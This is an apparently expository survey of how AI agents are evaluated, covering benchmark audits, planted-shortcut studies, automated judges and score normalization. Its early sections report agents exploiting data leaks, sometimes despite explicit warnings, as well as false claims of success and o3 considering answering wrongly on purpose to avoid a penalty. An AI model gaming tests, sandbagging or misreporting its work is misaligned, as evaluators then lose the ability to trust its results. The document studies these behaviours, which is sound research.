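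Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, applied a stricter standard to 84 passes on a benchmark of professional work. They re-ran the grader, traced where each answer came from, compared the agent's final report with the outcome and repeated each task five times. Only 19 passes cleared all four checks. A pass could also fail because the grader could not be re-run or because the results varied between attempts, so the other 65 were not all cases of cheating.

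### BaitBench

Audits of existing benchmarks can find shortcuts, but planting a shortcut makes it easier to measure how often agents take one. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven agents to build programs that make predictions from tables of artificial data. The agents could repeatedly check their score on a public test set, and a hidden set without the shortcut showed whether an improvement was real.

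There were three kinds of task. In one, records from the same source appeared in both the training set and the public test set, so an agent could partly look up the answers. In another, the public test records had near-copies in the training set. In the third, the labels were assigned by coin flip, so an agent could honestly achieve an accuracy of only about 50 per cent. Each agent attempted every kind of task with three sizes of dataset and two sets of instructions, ten times each.

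Two language-model judges examined 1,258 runs and on average classed 57.1 per cent as exploiting a shortcut. The rate was 82.5 per cent for shared sources, 72.5 per cent for near-copies and 16.3 per cent for coin flips. Across models, it ranged from 20.8 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, but Kimi recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs.

In half of the runs, the agent received a warning against leakage, duplicates and similar shortcuts. The warning lowered the exploitation rate by only 6.2 points, from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent. Each run with the warning was paired with a run without it that had the same agent, task, size and data. Of the 552 pairs with clear labels, 55 changed from exploiting to not exploiting with the warning, and 27 changed the other way. Most of the reduction came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 points.

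The 54.0 per cent is stronger evidence of misconduct than the overall figure, because an agent that had the warning broke an explicit rule if it used repeated sources in the training data. Without the warning, the instructions banned using the public test labels to build the solution but also told the agent to get the best score, so an agent that noticed the repeated sources could reasonably have considered them fair to use.

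Instructions worked much better in the software study. When Ludwig and colleagues told agents to write their own solutions and listed the sources they were not allowed to use, attempted shortcuts on SWE-bench Multilingual fell to between 9 and 14 per cent of runs. This may be because an agent can easily avoid looking up a solution, whereas the shortcuts in Prasad and colleagues' tasks were part of the data the agent had to analyse. The studies also tested different models, so comparing them cannot show whether this explanation is right.

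The instruction also narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 9.0 to 3.5 points. With internet access, success rates had ranged from 80.6 to 89.6 per cent, but with the instruction they ranged from 73.4 to 76.9. Much of the apparent difference in programming skill may therefore have been a difference in finding existing solutions.

### The limits of automated judges

Most of these results depend on language models judging logs, and judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. The two judges used by Prasad and colleagues agreed on 93.6 per cent of runs. On 25 mostly difficult cases with a clear human label, each judge matched the human in 19. The judges agreed with each other on 23 of these cases, but the human disagreed with both in five of them. Judges may also miss dishonest reports. Sediqin and colleagues cite research in which models detected false claims of success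 only somewhat better than chance because confident language misled them.

A judge's flags are less reliable when shortcuts are rare. Suppose a judge catches 80 per cent of shortcuts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest runs. If half of the runs contain a shortcut, 94 per cent of its flags are correct, but if only 1 per cent do, the figure falls to 14 per cent. An auditor therefore has to measure the judge's accuracy on the battery being audited, including on runs the judge did not flag.

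Grading programs also make mistakes. *Back to Basics* (2026) compared a model judge with grading programs on 3,689 attempts at web tasks and found that they agreed on 93.1 per cent. A person reviewed a sample of disagreements from an earlier version of the tasks, and judged that the programs had wrongly rejected 34 of the 36 attempts that only the judge had passed, and that the judge had wrongly rejected 19 of the 24 that only the programs had passed.

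*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) avoids judges by planting shortcuts whose use a program can detect. This is more reliable than using judges for the planted shortcuts, but it cannot detect the use of any others.

### Whether agents recognise the test

An agent may behave differently if it recognises that a task is a test, and generated tasks can contain clues to this, such as implausible data or a service that never works. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), agents often wrote that a constructed task was artificial or a test.

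*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined whether six models internally distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, a simple classifier using the models' internal activity identified the test prompt more than 70 per cent of the time. The models therefore process the two kinds of prompt differently, but this does not establish that they act differently.

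Evidence is mixed on whether agents behave differently when they think they are being tested. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which OpenAI's o3 considered answering physics questions wrongly because it expected a penalty for doing too well. In *Trilemma* (2026), 41 agents that voiced suspicion of a test deceived others about as often as agents that did not. That sample can rule out a large effect but not a modest one.

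Counting such remarks is also unreliable. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes a keyword search through 1,680 runs in which most hits had nothing to do with suspicion, for example because a task involved a program called an evaluator. Nor can a keyword search find suspicion that an agent does not express. A better test would be to run the same task with and without the suspected clue and compare the agent's actions instead of its remarks.

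## Scoring the battery and interpreting the results

Even after an audit has removed the faulty levels, the rewards in the remaining ones may not be comparable. An XLand episode lasts 900 steps, and a player earns reward on each step in which its goal is satisfied. If the goal is to hold a sphere, a perfect player scores almost 900 when the sphere starts at its feet, but only 100 when reaching it takes 800 steps. Falling 12 per cent short on the first task therefore lowers an average of raw rewards more than failing the second one completely.

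Such differences can reverse a ranking. In Procgen's hard setting, scores in CoinRun run from 5, which an agent gets without seeing the screen, to 10. In BigFish they run from 0 to 40. Suppose two agents get these scores:

| Agent | CoinRun | BigFish | Average of raw scores | Average after rescaling each game from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 0.625 |
| Second | 5 | 20 | 12.5 | 0.25 |

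The second agent has the higher raw average, although it does no better in CoinRun than an agent that cannot see.

### What counts as 0 and what counts as 1

Rescaling requires a decision about which scores become 0 and 1, and the batteries described so far make it differently.

| Battery | A score of 0 | A score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Procgen | What an agent gets without seeing the screen | A fixed maximum for each game |
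| XLand | No reward | The score of the best known agents |
| AutoEnv | No reward | A maximum that a program estimates for each level |

#### Fixed bounds

Cobbe and colleagues convert a raw score *R* with two constants for each game:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

To find the minimum score for each game, Procgen's designers trained agents whose view of the screen was blocked. The maximum follows directly from the rules in 11 of the 16 games. For three others, the designers generated many levels and averaged the highest reward achievable in each. For StarPilot and FruitBot, they used the score of a PPO agent after 8 billion training steps, whose play seemed very close to optimal.

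Scores can still fall outside the range. For example, HYPER++'s 2.28 on new Heist levels becomes −0.19, because a blind agent gets 3.5 there. Cutting the score off at zero would hide that HYPER++ did worse than the blind agent.

Rescaling also magnifies errors in games with a narrow range. If an agent's measured score is off by half a point, the rescaled score is off by 0.1 in CoinRun and by about 0.01 in BigFish. The main limitation is that someone has to work out the constants for every game, which is feasible for 16 games but not for thousands of generated ones.

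#### The best known agents

Stooke and colleagues did not know the best possible score for most XLand games, so they compared each new agent with known ones. For each game, they looked for the mixture of known agents with the highest score against its worst-case co-players. They then divided the new agent's score by that mixture's score.

A score of 1 therefore means "as good as the best reference agents", which may be far from perfect. The final agent's median score on the test set was 1.12, so it did better than the reference agents in more than half of the games. The scale also shifts whenever someone adds a stronger reference agent. An agent that satisfies its goal for 300 steps scores 1.2 if the best reference manages 250. If a new reference manages 600 steps, the same behaviour scores 0.5. Researchers can compare results over time only if they keep the reference agents fixed, as Stooke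 and colleagues did for the test set.

#### An estimated maximum

AutoEnv's estimate of the maximum can be too high or too low. It was too low in the currency-trading game, where GPT-5 scored 139 per cent. Zhang, Peng and colleagues report that GPT-5 averages 37.4 per cent and o3 averages 36.3 across the 18 environments that award points along the way. Without the trading game, GPT-5's average falls to 31.4 and o3's to 35.3. o3 would also be ahead if GPT-5's score in that game were capped at 100 per cent.

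Overestimating a game's maximum score does more harm than underestimating it, because the resulting scores don't look wrong. In the LifeSimulation environment, all seven models scored between 3 and 15 per cent. The game may be very hard, or its estimated maximum may be unreachable.

AutoEnv also does not subtract the score that an agent without the relevant skill would get. In ObjectManipulation, the models scored between 9.5 and 13.9 per cent, and GPT-4o-mini, by far the weakest model overall, tied with DeepSeek-V3.1. If random play earned 9 per cent there, chance could account for most of each score. Running a random agent in every environment would take little compute and would measure this baseline.

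### Percentiles instead of an average

Even with perfect rescaling, an average can hide failures. If an agent fails every task of a kind that makes up 1 per cent of the battery, its average falls by at most one point. One could instead report only the worst score, but then a single impossible task gives every agent a zero.

Stooke and colleagues report 51 numbers for each agent, the percentiles of its rescaled scores from the 0th (its worst game) to the 50th (the median). If the 10th percentile is 0.3, the agent scores at least 0.3 in about 90 per cent of the games. The researchers call one agent better than another only if it is at least as good at every percentile and strictly better at one or more. If each agent is ahead at some percentile, neither counts as better.

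Here is how the rule works with four agents and ten tasks:

| Agent | Scores on the ten tasks | Mean | 0th percentile | 25th percentile | 50th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 on all ten | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 on five, 0 on five | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 on six, 0 on four | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0.9 on nine, 0.45 on one | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A and B have the same mean, but A is better by this rule because it never fails completely. Stooke and colleagues chose the rule because they wanted agents with broad ability. They ignore percentiles above the 50th so that an agent cannot make up for failing most games by excelling at a few. Someone who can choose which tasks to give an agent might reasonably prefer B, which does half of them perfectly.

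The rule often cannot rank two agents. It cannot rank A and C, because A has the better worst score and C has the better median. It also cannot rank A and D, although D is far ahead on nine tasks and only slightly behind on its worst one. In a large battery, the 0th percentile depends on a single game, so chance alone could prevent a ranking. In the later stages of training, Stooke and colleagues compared agents only at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles.

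The percentiles showed progress that the median alone would have understated. Between the second and fifth generations of agents, the median rose from 0.79 to 1.12, while the 10th percentile rose from 0.23 to 0.82. The share of tasks on which agents earned any reward rose from 91 to 95 per cent, but this is a very lenient measure, because one rewarded step out of 900 is enough. The remaining 5 per cent of tasks were all impossible, for example because the agent had to make an unwilling opponent hold an object.

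Percentiles also don't show which tasks an agent failed. An agent that scored 1 on the five tasks B failed and 0 on the rest would have the same percentiles as B.

### Scores by factor of variation

To find out which tasks cause trouble, the designer can break the results down by the factors that the generator controls. Suppose two agents each solve 60 per cent of the maze battery:

| Doors | First agent (all sizes) | | Side length | Second agent (any number of doors) |
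|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | | 9 | 90% |
| 1 | 60% | | 13 | 60% |
| 2 | 30% | | 17 | 30% |

Both agents score 90 per cent on three of the nine combinations of maze size and number of doors, 60 per cent on another three and 30 per cent on the rest, so their means and percentiles are identical. Only the breakdown by combination shows that the first agent has trouble with keys and doors and the second with large mazes. The designer should report all nine scores, because if they were averaged separately by size and by number of doors, an agent that fails only large mazes with two doors would seem to have moderate trouble with both.

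A breakdown of scores can mislead if the scale differs between groups. XLand's final agent had higher rescaled scores in more competitive games and in games whose goals combined more conditions. These scores are relative to the reference agents, some of which had trained only on simpler games and were probably weak at complicated ones. The higher scores therefore do not mean that these games were easier for the final agent, and Stooke and colleagues interpret them as a larger improvement over the reference agents.

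AutoEnv has a similar problem. The seven models average 40.1 per cent in pass-or-fail environments and 32.3 per cent in those that award points. Zhang, Peng and colleagues suggest that pass-or-fail rewards are easier to obtain, but overestimated maximum scores could produce the same difference, since the maximum is known exactly in pass-or-fail environments and only estimated in the others. This problem is less likely to affect the comparison between environments that show the agent everything (39.8 per cent) and those that show only part (33.5 per cent), though these groups also contain different games.

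### XLand's hand-written tasks

A breakdown works only for recorded factors, and many generated tasks combine several demands. Stooke and colleagues found it hard to tell what an individual XLand task required, so they wrote 42 *probe tasks* by hand, each meant to test something a person could identify. Many of these could appear only rarely in training, or not at all, and the agents never trained on any of them before the test.

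#### What the agents did

The fourth- and fifth-generation agents behaved differently on the probe tasks. In one task, a sphere rolls down a slope, and the agent gets reward while the sphere is off the bottom floor and out of the agent's hands. The fourth-generation agent kept lifting the sphere and dropping it, which earned reward during each short fall. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked it with its body, often pinning it against a wall for the rest of the episode.

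In a version of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent always went for the yellow sphere. The older agent picked up a sphere at random. The newer one noticed the opponent's sphere and stole it. Neither agent deliberately took the purple sphere, which beats yellow. The newer agent had therefore learned to respond to its opponent, but not in the way the game was designed to reward.

The most striking success came in a world where the agent had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor without a ramp. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. Higher floors were always accessible in the training worlds, so the agent could not have memorised this solution. But Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that it may simply tend to throw things around when it does not know what to do. It is impossible to tell from a single success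 whether the agent was doing that or looking for a ramp. Researchers could test this by running the task many times with slabs too short to help, because an agent looking for a ramp should pay less attention to them.

In a more controlled test, the researchers changed the agent's goal partway through 500 simple tasks. The agent did almost as well as when they also cleared its memory at the change, which is good evidence that the old goal did not interfere with the new one.

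Stooke and colleagues also tested for behaviour that a score would miss. Two agents each had to put one of two spheres on a different floor, and they could avoid conflict by choosing different spheres. The researchers paired 13 saved versions of the agent in every combination, with 1,000 worlds for each pair. Later versions avoided conflict more often when playing against copies of themselves, although this did not earn them more reward on average.

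#### Where the agents failed

In some probe tasks, the agents never got any reward. When a chasm separated them from an object, they fell in and could not get out. Training worlds had no inescapable areas, so the agents had never had a reason to avoid one. They also failed when they had to build several ramps in a row. In another task, the other player followed the agent around, and the agent only had to lead it to a particular floor but never tried to.

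Each of these failures suggests a specific gap in the generator. A designer could add chasms to it, or players that follow the agent, then see whether new agents cope with them. The 42 tasks cannot be used to estimate how common such gaps are, because their designers chose interesting tasks rather than random ones.

Stooke and colleagues also gave the agent about 30 minutes of extra training on each of several probe tasks. Its average reward rose from 39 to 77 per cent of the theoretical limit of 900, while an agent trained from scratch for the same time reached 9 per cent. After this training, the agent could also lead the other player to the right floor in an easy version of that task. The XLand paper reports an average improvement of 340 per cent, although the average reward only about doubled. The larger figure is presumably the average of each task's percentage increase, which can be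 large even for a small gain if the task's initial score was low.

### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

Writing probe tasks takes time, so some researchers instead rate existing tasks by what they require. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides scoring guides for 18 kinds of demand: 11 cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five areas of knowledge, how unusual a question is, and how long it takes. Ratings run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. GPT-4o used these guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people on a sample.

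To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues use only the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. They plot the model's success rate against the level of demand and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science.

The model answered 62 per cent of the questions in that calculation correctly. If the test contained 500 copies of every level-5 question, the model's accuracy would fall below 40 per cent, but its estimated ability would still be 4.3. The Rasch model also separates ability from difficulty, but it estimates difficulty from the results of many agents. Here difficulty comes from the ratings, so a model's ability estimate stays the same when researchers test other models.

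Adding questions leaves the estimated ability unchanged only to the extent that questions with the same rating are equally hard. If someone added copies of only the hardest level-5 questions, the success rate at level 5 would fall, and so would the estimated ability.

A model's scores on the 18 abilities form its *ability profile*, which researchers can compare with the demands of a task. If a model's logical reasoning is at level 2 and a question requires level 4, the model will probably fail, however much it knows. Zhou and colleagues found that larger models scored higher mainly on knowledge, while models trained to reason at length did better in quantitative and logical reasoning and, more surprisingly, in understanding other minds.

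The ratings also show what a benchmark tests. Many benchmarks had too few questions at some levels of the ability they were supposed to measure, or required substantial use of other abilities. Most required no spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds. A designer could rate a generated battery this way before running any agents. The ratings for the maze battery would probably vary in only a few abilities, and adding more seeds would not change that.

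Two later papers also describe tasks by their demands. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose a small set of questions that can stand in for a larger benchmark. *ClawTrack* (2026) labels 320 office and everyday tasks for language-model agents by the capabilities they need. Of these tasks, 87 per cent need planning and 83 per cent need searching. Only about 42 do not need planning, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how agents perform on such tasks. The labels are also yes-or-no, so they cannot distinguish a task with two steps from one with twenty. Zhou and colleagues' scales could make that distinction, but the first version covers only text, and the team suggests adding dimensions for agents.

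### Do the scores predict anything outside the generator?

People who use a generated battery usually want to know how agents will do on tasks the generator did not make. The most direct way to test whether battery scores predict this is to run the same agents on both kinds of task.

In a limited version of this, Stooke and colleagues followed one agent through training and found that its scores on six hand-written tasks improved along with its percentiles on generated ones. This is encouraging, but an agent gets better at almost everything during training, so the scores could rise together without measuring the same abilities. The hand-written tasks also used the same physics and objects as the generated ones.

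Zhou and colleagues tested prediction more strictly. For each language model, they trained a simple program to predict from ratings of a question's demands whether the model would answer correctly. On new tasks and new benchmarks, these programs predicted better than programs that used the question's text. Predictions based on the model's average score were much less accurate, since they were the same for easy and hard questions. This is good evidence that descriptions of demands help predict performance across different tests, but the questions came from existing benchmarks and did not require a model to act in an environment.

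#### ClawEnvKit's pairing with human-written tasks

Each of the 104 tasks in ClawEnvKit's small battery has a counterpart in the human-written Claw-Eval, which seems to make the battery ideal for such a test. *ClawEnvKit* compares only the quality of the tasks, not agents' scores on the two sets, so it provides no evidence that an agent that does well on one will do well on the other.

The tasks in each pair are also only loosely matched, because the generator received only the services and a difficulty level, as in "Generate a medium-difficulty task using the Gmail service". One task might require finding a figure in three long email threads, while the other might only require drafting a short reply.

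The paper takes two positions on whether simulated services are realistic enough. In one appendix, it argues that they are, because an agent needs the same skills to call a simulated email service as a real one with the same commands. In another, it warns that an agent could exploit the predictable responses of simulated services and then fail on real ones, where logins expire, formats change and mailboxes contain years of history. The first argument is convincing for sending an email but not for deciding which email to send. The WorkWorlds results support the warning, since agents did better when an environment contained only what the task needed.

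The missing comparison will require carefully chosen human-written tasks with sound grading. According to *Reward Engine* (2026), Claw-Eval now has 300 tasks, including 38 with several turns of conversation, a type that *ClawEnvKit* leaves for future work. *Reward Engine* uses 104 task versions from 68 scenarios, 36 of which appear in two languages. A comparison should count each two-language pair as one scenario. *Claw-Eval* (2026) describes three studies in which pairs of doctoral students checked its grading without seeing the automatic grades. Such checks can establish whether a grade is right, but not whether it predicts success elsewhere.

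#### Agreement in rankings

Suppose someone ran eight models on both sets and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. With eight models, the correlation must be at least about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

Noise limits how closely model rankings on a generated battery can match rankings on human-written tasks. The rankings of eight models on ClawEnvKit's own full and small batteries correlate at 0.86, even though the same generator made both. A correlation of about 0.8 with human-written tasks would therefore be close to the highest one could expect from a battery of this size.

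A ranking can also depend on how the scoring rule combines measures such as task completion and safety. On the full battery, the small model GPT-5-nano scores 54.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 52.4. Opus completes slightly more of the work (49.7 per cent against 48.9), but it breaks safety rules more often, and any violation reduces a task's score to zero. Without that penalty, Opus would lead by less than a point. If a human-written test ranked Opus first, the two tests might still give similar results for how well each model completes tasks.

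A model's score also depends on the agent program it runs in. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 53.2 and 69.0 across programs, a range about as wide as the one between the eight models, which scored from 43.6 to 58.8. A model's score in one program predicts little about its score in another, even on the same tasks.

#### Agreement in what is measured

Two tests can rank agents identically and still measure different things. Consider these invented results:

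| Agent | Generated tasks | Human-written tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 35% |
| B | 55% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 62% |
| C after practising on the generator | 85% | 63% |

The rankings agree perfectly. Across the first three agents, a 15-point difference on generated tasks corresponds to a difference of 12 to 15 points on human-written ones. But when C gained 15 points on generated tasks through practice, it improved by only one point on the human-written tasks. A, B and C may differ in general ability, which helps with both kinds of task, while practice taught C something useful mainly in the generator's tasks.

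This agreement also fails to hold for agents that follow a proxy goal, such as always heading for the corner. A comparison without such agents would not reveal the problem.

Researchers should include agents with similar overall ability but different training, and check whether gains on the generated tasks come with gains on the human-written ones. They can also compare what makes tasks hard in each set. If involving a second service lowers success by 10 points in generated tasks but by 30 in human-written ones, the generated tasks probably make coordinating services too easy, even when the agents rank in the same order on both sets.
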